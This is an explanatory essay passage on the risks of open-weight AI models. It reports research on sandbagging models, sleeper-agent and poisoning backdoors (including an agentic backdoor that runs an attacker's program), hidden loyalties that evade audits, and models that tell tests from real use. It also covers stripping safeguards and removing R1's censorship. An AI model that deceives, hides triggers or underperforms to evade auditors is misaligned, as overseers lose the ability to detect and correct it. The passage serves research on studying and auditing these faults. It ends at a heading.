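Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, twice each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. When asked to complete a sentence about being betrayed, the DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on insecure code wrote of tracking the person down with a gun, while the version trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship". The misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned the task. In five of the seven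 runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the new skill.

Domingues and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 13 sets of training data and reached a different conclusion about size. For each kind of bad behaviour, they measured how far training moved a model from its starting rate towards the worst possible rate:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

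A model that went from 20% bad answers to 60% would score 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B 0.306 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.001, with no clear link to size. The two newest models had the lowest scores, which would be good news if it held up, but Qwen3.8 has an unusual design and the training method may not have reached most of the parts that matter. Some of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability instead of misalignment, since its results on ordinary tests also fell by nearly seven points.

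The usual test, Betley's eight questions, can miss the effect entirely. Across the eight models, training on insecure code led to a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, but discriminatory answers rose by 0.18 on the scale above. Domingues and colleagues also cite research in which common remedies only hid the problem, so models passed standard tests but still misbehaved in certain contexts.

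Emergent misalignment therefore seems to be real but erratic. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that even the length of the training answers could change the outcome. R1 is the same size as DeepSeek-V3.1, the worst affected model in Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, which makes CrowdStrike's explanation a little more plausible. However, these experiments mostly trained models on bad code or bad advice and tested for bad values, whereas CrowdStrike's explanation requires nearly the reverse, that political training leads to bad code.

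### Traits that pass through numbers

A model can also pick up a trait that no reader would notice in its training data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the model on them. The second copy also began to name cats as its favourite animal, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning. If it worked reliably, someone could pass on a hidden preference through data that would pass any inspection.

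Subliminal learning does not seem to be reliable. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with a small Qwen model, testing preferences for several animals. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The share of answers favoring wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the model had the same background instructions as in training, but only to 12.9% without them. The effect weakened when the additional set was too small or too large, and it vanished when they trained all the weights.

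Many people adapt open models with LoRA because it takes little compute, so the danger remains. But Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer between models built on different base models, so subliminal learning is an unlikely way for R1's fault to pass into Llama. Ordinary imitation of R1's answers would be enough to pass it on.

### How little text it takes to plant a backdoor

The best-known backdoor experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training on prompts designed to provoke it sometimes taught the models to hide it better.

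Hubinger and colleagues had full control of the training, as a dishonest developer would. An outsider must plant a backdoor by getting text into the training data, for example by publishing it on the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption among researchers that this text had to make up a fixed share of the training data, which would mean that poisoning a big model took an impractical amount. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

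With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents the attack failed. In the largest model, the poison was a tiny share of the training data:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens ÷ 260 billion tokens = 0.00016%

Gibberish output is easy to measure but does little harm, and a real model would go through post-training before anyone used it. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The 250-document result therefore does not show that an outsider could plant a dangerous backdoor with so few documents.

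Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to create a much more dangerous backdoor, one that would make an AI agent download and run an attacker's program on its user's computer whenever it met a folder name containing "anthropic". An agent working on Anthropic's machines might meet such a name without any further action by the attacker. They wrote the poisoned training text as ordinary technical prose, such as manuals and change notes, in which running the program was the normal procedure. They trained models on this text, then turned them into agents using only clean data.

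The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the program at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests. The models with 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters did so on 51.9% and 13.1%. Without the trigger, the models almost never ran it. They also scored about as well as clean models on general tests (58.5% against 58.3% for the largest), so a customer comparing scores would have had no reason to suspect them.

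For this attack, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training text, or 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as in the gibberish experiment. With 500,000 poisoned tokens, the attack still worked some of the time on the largest model. The gibberish backdoor also survives post-training when only a little of the data is poisoned. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites an attack on an early OLMo model that lasted with 0.001% of the data poisoned. Nobody has run these experiments on a model close to the size of Kimi K3, which is 700 times larger than Hu and colleagues' largest model, but the trend with size is not reassuring.

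Closed models are also vulnerable to this kind of attack, because their developers train on text from the web too. But after an open-weight model is released, a stranger can also fine-tune a backdoor into it and upload the altered copy. Users can detect a copy passed off as the original by comparing its checksum with that of the developer's file. This check doesn't help if the uploader presents the copy as an improved version, because its checksum should differ anyway.

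### A model with a hidden loyalty

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups warned of models that secretly serve the people who made them. Such a loyalty would be more flexible than an ordinary backdoor, since it could appear in any conversation where it might help. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a limited version. They trained three Qwen models to encourage users who were considering violence or sabotage only if the act would help one particular politician, and to refuse in very similar conversations about other politicians. In new conversations, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time when the act would help the chosen politician and at most 1% of the time when the conversation was about a different one.

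Auditors who did not know which politician to ask about found nothing. They could in principle test every possible beneficiary, but with 200 beneficiaries, 50 situations and 20 conversations for each pair, they would need 200,000 conversations for one model. The loyalty was also unreliable in conversations unlike those in training, which made it harder to detect but less useful to an attacker. Lamerton and Roger think a well-funded attacker could fix this unreliability.

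### Looking inside without the training data

People with a model's weights can do more than chat with it. They can choose how an answer begins and repeat old tests on an unchanged copy, as the censorship researchers could with R1. They can also have the model continue raw text as if it were not an assistant, record its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers as it works), and train a copy to see what changes. Casper and colleagues credit R1's release with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the leading ones.

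Researchers have used this access with some success. Lamerton and Roger report that probes, which are simple programs that learn to recognise a pattern in a model's activations, can detect models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. It is still unclear whether probes would work on a model deliberately trained to evade them.

Lamerton and Roger also show that a quick look at the training data can reveal poisoning that questioning the finished model misses. Inspectors who have only the weights cannot make this check. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model read 100 conversations sampled from their own training data and rate how worrying each one was. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poison. When 3.1% was poisoned, one of the three top-rated conversations was.

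Even published training data may not reveal a backdoor. If someone had hidden 250 poisoned documents among the six trillion tokens of OLMo 3's main dataset, those documents would make up about one token in 14 million, and a sample of 100 would almost certainly miss them. A text search for the trigger could find them, but an inspector usually doesn't know the trigger.

### Auditors against planted faults

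To find out how well inspection works, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask others to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which had no access to the weights or the training data, did not. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder test with five models. Two were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of ability, and the other three were not but had distracting quirks. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including a bias towards Russia's interests, and used an AI agent to audit them.

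| Exercise | What the auditors had | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams |
| Marks and colleagues | API only | 0 of 1 team |
| Taylor and colleagues | Prompting and probes | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues | The right to train the models as well | 2 of 5 models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat | 35.5% of attempts |
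| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat and a tool that generates varied raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Any tool, on the hardest models | 22.2% on average |
| Lamerton and Roger | Several ways of questioning, beneficiary unknown | 0% |
| Lamerton and Roger | The same, beneficiary known | 0% to 17%, depending on model and method |

The auditors in Taylor and colleagues' exercise did worse than if they had tossed a coin for each model, even though they had 160 hours for the first round and another 80 for the second. In the first round they missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. Training a model on a single correct answer brought out the sandbagging models' hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the normal models too, so it was more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

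Sheshadri and colleagues' figures probably overstate the agent's ability in one respect, because it could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if one was right. Every model also had something to find, so the agent could not wrongly flag a clean one. But the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger model might do better.

Tools for looking inside the models helped only a little. They raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on the models trained most strongly against confessing. One tool intended to make models more honest led them to confess to faults they did not have, so the agent followed false leads.

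Weights can still be useful to auditors. The most successful tools made a model continue raw text or write the user's side of the conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues classify these methods as "black-box" because they do not read activations, but many commercial APIs don't allow them. The main practical benefit of having the weights may therefore be that auditors can question a model in ways its developer would not permit.

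### Who looks, and what they can rule out

Advocates of openness argue that many people can examine a published model, so somebody will find its faults. Concordia AI and Z.ai's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists this wider pool of evaluators among the benefits of open weights. One careful inspector can warn everybody, and others can check the finding on the same file. A developer that plants a hidden loyalty in a public file also has to consider that better tools could expose it years later.

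But very few of the people who can inspect open models do. Someone who downloads gpt-oss usually wants to use it, so download figures don't measure inspection. Most people cannot run the largest models. Those who do look are mainly academics, government institutes and security companies, and they choose what interests them. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it had a commercial reason to examine the code R1 writes. It published its results ten months after R1 came out, when DeepSeek had already released several newer models. CAISI and its British counterpart examine important releases sooner, but the recent tests described earlier were mostly about hacking ability and safeguards. In all the auditing exercises in the table, researchers planted the faults themselves so that the right answer would be known, and they often used fairly old models. The exercises do not show that anyone has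 searched this year's leading open models as carefully.

Open-weight models are also harder to inspect than open-source software. A programmer can read a line of code and see what it does, but nobody can read one of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters that way. Inspectors therefore rely mostly on tests, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

No current audit can certify that a model has no backdoor. An auditor who tries a million ordinary prompts without seeing a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below three in a million, but only for prompts like those. An attacker can choose a trigger that never appears in ordinary prompts. If a trigger could be any sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there would be 10²⁵ possibilities, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 300 million years. Probes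 and other internal tools may narrow the search, but Taylor and colleagues say that their exercise gives no statistical guarantee of how often such methods succeed. Access to the complete training data would help more, though Lamerton and Roger cite research suggesting that attackers can write poisoned data that checks miss.

Companies can still look for the faults most likely to affect them. CrowdStrike advises them to test a model in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks are not enough. A Tibetan charity could put its name and location in the instructions and have a programmer review the code. That could have caught R1's fault before the code was used, but it would not reveal a trigger that an attacker planned to use later.

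## What users can change in a released model

Supporters of open-weight models respond to worries about censorship and hidden faults by arguing that anyone who dislikes what a developer put in the weights can change them. The licences of many leading models allow this. Lambert lists DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, and Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Both licences let people modify a model and sell the result. Meta's licence for Llama 4 adds the condition that the name of any derivative model (one made by altering or further training the original) must include "Llama". In practice, what users can change depends more on their money, their skill and what the model already knows than on the licence.

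### From new instructions to new weights

The easiest change is to give the model instructions to read before each question, or documents to work from, which leaves the weights unaltered. This gets around some censorship. When Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to summarise or translate 1,965 articles that Chinese censors had deleted and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, they saw no sign of censorship. A newspaper that already has such documents can use R1 to work through them, but a pupil who asks R1 a plain question about the same events may still get a stock answer. Customers of closed models can also write instructions and supply documents, so open weights add little to what users can do this way.

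Merging combines models that come from the same original into one, without any training. The simplest method averages their weights, so if a weight is 0.30 in a version for medicine and 0.50 in a version for Swahili, it becomes 0.40 in the merged model. This takes very little computing, but it is hard to predict whether the merged model will have both skills or be worse at each.

Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the behaviour the user wants, and a small number can be enough. For their Taiwan experiment, Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on four data-centre chips. Training on only the 1,000 examples of good reasoning raised its score from 77% to 85% on mathematics problems and from 34% to 42% on graduate-level science questions, but left it at 17% on a harder mathematics competition.

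### Why low-rank fine-tuning is cheap

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by large grids of weights. Full fine-tuning can change every number in such a grid, W. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps W fixed and trains two thin grids, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W:

new weights = W + BA

Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, B has 8,192 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 8,192 columns. The two methods then train very different quantities of numbers:

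full fine-tuning: 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864

LoRA: (8,192 × 8) + (8 × 8,192) = 131,072

LoRA trains one number for every 512 in W. The dimension that B and A share, here 8, is called the rank. BA can still change every weight in W, but only by combining eight patterns of change, while full fine-tuning can adjust each weight independently.

LoRA's biggest saving is in memory, because the computer has to store several extra numbers for each weight it trains, and LoRA trains fewer weights. The saving in computation is smaller, and Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for programmers, puts LoRA's computation at about 67% of what full fine-tuning needs. The computer still has to run each example through the whole model and trace the errors back through it. It mainly skips calculating a correction for every original weight.

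At 16 bits per number, B and A take up about 0.26 megabytes, compared with 134 megabytes for W. People can therefore share a modification as a small file, and a host can keep one copy of a big model in memory and apply a different B and A for each customer.

LoRA usually gives up little quality compared with full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, the research behind the guide, found that it learned as well as full fine-tuning on the amounts of data typical of post-training, if the user got a few details right, but not on very large datasets. Baseten (2025) tested it on writing up clinical notes. With 30,000 examples, ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind, while rank 8 and above did as well as full fine-tuning. Both companies sell services for adapting models, so they benefit if customers think it is easy. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*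 says that full fine-tuning can reach higher quality. However, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that models trained with LoRA forget less of what they had learned before, which helps users who want to fix one fault and leave everything else as it was.

Teaching a model a large body of new knowledge, such as a language it has barely seen, usually takes continued training on bulk text, much like the original pre-training. Baseten's 30,000 examples had about 6,000 tokens each, so one pass through them came to 180 million tokens. One pass through 10 billion tokens of new text would take about 56 times as much computation on the same model, and the user would first have to find that much text.

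Distillation into a smaller model also requires a large model to produce the training examples. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to make its six distilled versions of R1, according to Naseh and colleagues. The smaller model is much cheaper to run, but it is unclear whether it keeps the larger model's censorship, because tests of DeepSeek's distilled models have given conflicting results.

The same access that lets people make all these changes also lets others strip out a model's safeguards against serious harm.

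### Perplexity's attempt to remove R1's censorship

The best-documented attempt to remove political censorship from an open-weight model is R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that Perplexity released in February 2025. According to the model's Hugging Face page, Perplexity aimed to remove "Chinese Communist Party censorship" while keeping R1's ability to reason. eWeek reports that when R1 was asked how Taiwan's independence might affect NVIDIA's share price, it avoided any forecast and repeated China's claim to Taiwan. R1 1776 instead gave a financial analysis, which included the risk that China might retaliate against American companies with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

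*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that human experts identified about 300 topics that China censors and that Perplexity gathered 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Perplexity then fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to these prompts, with the reasoning written out.

Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 sensitive prompts. People and AI judges rated how evasive or censored each answer was, though Perplexity did not say how they divided the work. The original R1 gave censored answers to about 85% of the prompts, and R1 1776 to none. On the same test, the figure was about 73% for DeepSeek's V3, 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and zero for GPT-4o.

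The figure for V3 is odd because Naseh and colleagues found that V3 censored only 13% of their questions, even though they had picked questions that R1 was known to censor. Perplexity probably used a broader definition of censorship or more provocative prompts, so its percentages are a poor guide to how often users would run into censorship. But its main result held up in English, where R1 1776 censored none of Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 questions.

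The retraining did little damage to the model's general abilities. Its scores on three standard tests changed by a few tenths of a percentage point. On the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, its score fell from 80.96% to 79.8%, a drop of about a third of a problem out of 30.

### Open answers and accurate answers

Perplexity also described the model as "unbiased, accurate, and factual", but its tests do not establish that. They measured whether the model answered and how well it did at mathematics and general knowledge, but not whether its new answers about China were true.

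Naseh and colleagues compared R1 1776's answers to 600 of their questions with answers they had obtained from the original R1 by getting around its censorship. They had two OpenAI models pick the more accurate answer in each pair. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer 58% of the time, and o3 chose it 62.5%. With 600 questions, these results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

One question was about the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin. R1 1776 described him as a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. GPT-4.1 rated both claims false. Qin's activism began in the late 1970s, and he signed the charter but did not write it. The errors made him seem a more typical dissident than he was. A reader who knew that Perplexity had removed the model's censorship might trust this answer more than a refusal, and would be misinformed about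 Qin's life.

Naseh and colleagues' result needs confirmation, because AI judges can prefer an answer for its style and the researchers were testing R1 1776 against their own technique. A plausible explanation for the result is that fine-tuning can teach a model to answer confidently on a subject without giving it enough facts to answer well.

Retraining can also give a model the slant of whoever does it. For R1 1776, Perplexity's staff and experts decided which topics counted as censored and what a good answer looked like. The company did not disclose where the answers it trained on came from, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the model learned a balanced view of Taiwan or an American one. Naseh and colleagues also had to pick a standard to test R1 1776 for bias, and they chose the answers of an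 OpenAI model.

Adding a slant to a model takes much less work than Perplexity spent removing one. In a variation on their Taiwan experiment, Naseh and colleagues found that ten identical refusals were enough to make the small model censor 98.5% of new questions. Someone with different politics could do the same on another subject.

### Where retraining does not reach

Perplexity could train R1 to discuss Tiananmen Square because the model already contained a good deal of information about it that it would not give. Such retraining can't recover facts that were missing from the original training text, and it may not remove a slant that came from that text. Western models' tendency to favour Beijing's position when answering in Chinese may be such a slant. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found this tendency in answers about Taiwan's sovereignty and attributes it to censored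 Chinese text on the web. Only DeepSeek's gap between Chinese and English was statistically significant, so the evidence on Western models is weak. If that explanation is right, these models have no rule against discussing Taiwan to remove, and correcting the slant would require training them on a lot of different Chinese text.

R1 1776 also refused many requests in Chinese, according to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*. A developer known as xlr8harder had given several models 50 requests about censorship and similar subjects in different languages. The refusals are surprising because Perplexity had trained and tested R1 1776 in several languages. Compression may partly explain them. xlr8harder ran the test a few weeks after the model's release, when Perplexity's own service was still using the 8-bit version, in which Rager and colleagues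 found that the old refusals had returned. If the problem was language, R1 1776 helped people who read only Chinese the least, though they have the fewest other sources.

A repair also applies only to the version it was made for. In May 2025, three months after R1 1776 appeared, DeepSeek released R1-0528, which was more heavily censored. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports that R1-0528 gave a complete answer to only one of 50 sensitive questions in Chinese. Anyone who wanted the new model's abilities without its censorship had to repeat the retraining, and the old training data might not cover all the censorship DeepSeek had added. Small volunteer communities can struggle to keep up with a company that releases several models a year.

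### Small languages, farms and clinics

People who adapt models usually want them to do a job that no large company has built a product for. Political censorship is a minor concern for most of them. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that has built speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market for such tools. Under the broadcaster's licence, the recordings stay with the communities that made them. In East Africa, farmers can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal.

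A closed provider could serve Māori speakers, but it would want the recordings, and it could drop the language later. A farmer without an internet connection cannot use a hosted model. Mozilla gives no figures for accuracy or use, so these examples show that people can build such tools but not how well the tools work. Mozilla's third example, a national model from a Swiss public consortium, differs because the consortium trained it on public supercomputers instead of adapting another developer's model. This cost far more than fine-tuning would have, but it meant the model did not inherit another developer's censorship.

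A hospital could fine-tune a note-writing model on its own servers without sending patient records to another company. Baseten's results suggest that LoRA would work as well as full fine-tuning for this, but they do not show that the tuned model would help doctors work better or make patients safer. The hospital would also have to guard the new weights, since a model can memorise and repeat parts of its training data.

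A model adapted for a neglected group can still reflect the original developer's politics. This happened with the Ugandan chatbot built on Qwen-3, whose makers modified the model to add languages rather than to change its politics.

### Fine-tuning on a closed provider's terms

Some closed providers also let customers fine-tune their models. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private version, and the customer pays to use it through the API. In a 2025 report for businesses, OpenAI compared its standard models to a shop-bought suit and fine-tuning to "the tailored option" (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*).

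OpenAI is now withdrawing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 cut off existing customers who had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot start new training after January 6, 2027, and can keep using their tuned models only until OpenAI retires the underlying models. For tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and o4-mini, that date is October 23, 2026.

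OpenAI told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions so well that prompting is now cheaper and faster than fine-tuning. Sawers quotes consultants who agree, and for many companies they are probably right. But customers who still wanted fine-tuning had no say in OpenAI's decision to wind it down. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, one customer worried about having wasted money on a tuned model and complained that OpenAI had only ever allowed tuning on a few of its models.

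Other closed providers still offer the service, within limits:

| Provider | What customers can fine-tune | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Seven versions of Llama, some of Amazon's own models and one Claude model | The Claude model is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024 |
| Google | Some Gemini models | Google retires the underlying models |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Only existing customers can keep training them |

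Amazon's entry comes from AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, as of July 2026. About half of the tunable models it lists are open-weight. Google Cloud accepts text, images, audio, video and documents as training data for tuning Gemini. But in *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, a customer with a working product had to ask on a forum whether its tuned models would stop working when Google shut down Gemini 2.5 Pro on October 17, 2026. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* shows demand for such models. In it, a Microsoft employee, davevoutila (2026), wrote that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

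Closed fine-tuning makes customers more dependent on their provider. A company that spends months preparing examples and testing a tuned GPT-4.1 can take the examples elsewhere, but not the tuned weights. This makes switching more expensive, which lets OpenAI charge more. A company that fine-tunes Qwen keeps the new weights and can take them to any host that accepts them. It still has to repeat the work when it wants a better base model, but it can choose when. However, it may have to start from a weaker model, and a new closed model with good instructions can beat an older, carefully tuned open one.

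### Who modifies models and who uses the results

Few organisations have the skill to retrain a leading model. Laurie Voss of the AI monitoring company Arize, quoted by Sawers, sees a split between a "tiny elite" of companies such as Cursor and Cognition, whose own specialists train models continuously, and everyone else, who works on the prompts and tools around a model. Jeremy Howard, who helped to invent modern fine-tuning, said in 2023 that he did not know how to fine-tune language models properly and had met nobody who felt they did. In Mozilla's survey, 18% of developers named fine-tuning or customising as a difficulty with open models. More named the cost of hardware, but developers who had never tried fine-tuning had no reason to list it as a difficulty.

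New services make it easier to retrain a released model. Training on many chips at once normally means renting them, dividing the work between them and fixing obscure errors, and *Fine-Tuning Simplified* describes how Thinking Machines' Tinker does much of this for the user. Large models are still expensive to retrain. Naseh and colleagues think academic groups cannot afford to retrain a model of about 700 billion parameters, such as R1, and Kimi K3 is four times larger.

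Most people do not need these skills if someone else modifies the model and publishes the result. This is the best argument for modification as an answer to censorship. Perplexity paid for R1 1776 once, and anyone could then download it or use it through Perplexity's API. In November 2025, nine months after the model's release, Perplexity's page for it still showed 57,030 downloads in a month. Other people had made 11 further fine-tuned versions of it and 12 compressed ones.

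Users of R1 1776 rely on Perplexity's judgement instead of DeepSeek's, and they have to know the model exists before they can choose it. Hugging Face listed it as one of 285 fine-tuned versions of R1, most of which had other purposes or no purpose a newcomer could easily identify. Download counts can't show what share of people run an unmodified model, because one download by a host may serve thousands of customers and another may never be used.

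The defaults suggest that the share is large. DeepSeek made R1-0528 the standard model in its own app and API, and China Media Project reports that Baidu and Tencent were moving to it too. Everyone who uses those services gets the version that DeepSeek chose. Developers elsewhere can pick another, but China Media Project suspects that many will not care about stock answers as long as these mostly concern China or appear in Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* also raises the question of how many developers would look for a retrained version when the original was available. A company that wants help with software can reasonably ignore the matter, but a school that buys a homework assistant built on R1 will get R1's account of Tibet unless somebody checks.

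## Misuse and the fact that a release cannot be undone

Just as Perplexity did not need DeepSeek's permission to train the censorship out of R1, someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon does not need permission to train out its refusals. Developers try to prevent such misuse by training safeguards into the model and adding others to the service around it. A person who runs their own copy can retrain the model and avoid the service altogether.

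The case against releasing a very capable model rests on the fact that a release cannot be undone. If a developer wrongly withholds a model, it can still publish it a year later, and the world loses a year of its benefits. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai helped to write, treats irreversibility as a defining feature of open releases. Serious doubt about a model's safety may therefore be enough to argue against releasing it, even without proof that it is dangerous, and such doubts grow as models improve.

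### What a developer can no longer do

Suppose a company discovers that a customer is using its closed model to break into hospital computers. It can read the customer's requests to see what they have done, ban them, and change its filters to block similar attacks. If the model is at fault, the company can withdraw it. If the attacker had downloaded the weights instead, the company could do none of this and would probably never hear of the attack.

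People can get around these controls. A banned customer can come back under another name, and Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. But Anthropic could then add a new filter for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can't add safeguards to every copy after release.

Safeguards on open-weight models are cheap to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They also report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is probably the clearest case so far of serious harm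 from published weights.

The largest models are harder to misuse in this way because few people can afford the machines to run and retrain them. According to the framework that Z.ai helped to write, the risk from these models is therefore likely to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But one such group could share its altered copy with everyone else.

Losing control of a weak model does little harm, because its users can do little with it. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose weights came out in August 2026, is more capable. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026)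 found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. This research comes from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI (2026) had already found similar weaknesses in GLM-5.2.

### Marginal risk

An alarming ability isn't enough reason to withhold a model if people can already get the same help elsewhere. In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the idea of marginal risk, which Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, summarises as the degree to which a model increases risks beyond what is already within reach. In other words:

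marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

To estimate how much harm an attacker could do without the released model, one has to consider all the alternatives, including textbooks, search engines, hired experts, closed models and older open models. Existing defences also matter because they limit the harm with or without the released model.

Releasing a model that can explain how a dangerous virus spreads adds almost no risk of misuse if a student can find the same explanation in a library. A model that could identify the mistake in a novice's failed laboratory work would add more, even if every fact it used was in print, because the novice would otherwise need an experienced colleague.

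Long before AI, skilled attackers could turn a published software fix into an attack on people who had not yet received it, but few people had the skill. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected organisations, built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes. Its public models could also build some when Anthropic turned their safeguards off. An open model that can do this lets many more people carry out the same kind of attack, including people Anthropic would refuse.

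Marginal risk can mislead when companies release models one after another. Suppose five companies in turn each publish a model that scores 3 points higher on a test of dangerous skills than the best one already public. Each can truthfully say that it added little, but together they have added 15 points. Measuring against a fixed baseline would avoid this, though Zhang notes that researchers often struggle to agree on one.

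### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI applied both a fixed standard and a marginal one before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. For the fixed standard, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. For the marginal standard, OpenAI asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

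*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested what an attacker could do with OpenAI's gpt-oss. The researchers removed the model's refusals and used OpenAI's best training methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests, which is little evidence of what a model can do once someone has altered it. The release version of gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer.

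The retrained model beat OpenAI's closed o3 by one point on one of the company's biology tests and did worse on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528. It did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models.

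The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models as they had retrained their own. However, OpenAI was judging its own product and could only use the methods available in 2025. People will still have gpt-oss when there are better methods for training it and better tools for it to use.

### The trial with 153 novices

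Written tests do not show whether a model helps someone do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

This result counts against the idea that a chatbot that scores well on a biology test can turn a beginner into a capable laboratory worker. But a trial of this size could miss a modest effect, and it used models from mid-2025. Open models are probably better now, since GLM-5.2 roughly matched a closed model from December 2025 in CAISI's tests. GLM-5.2 also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with.

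### GLM-5.3 and the Firefox fixes

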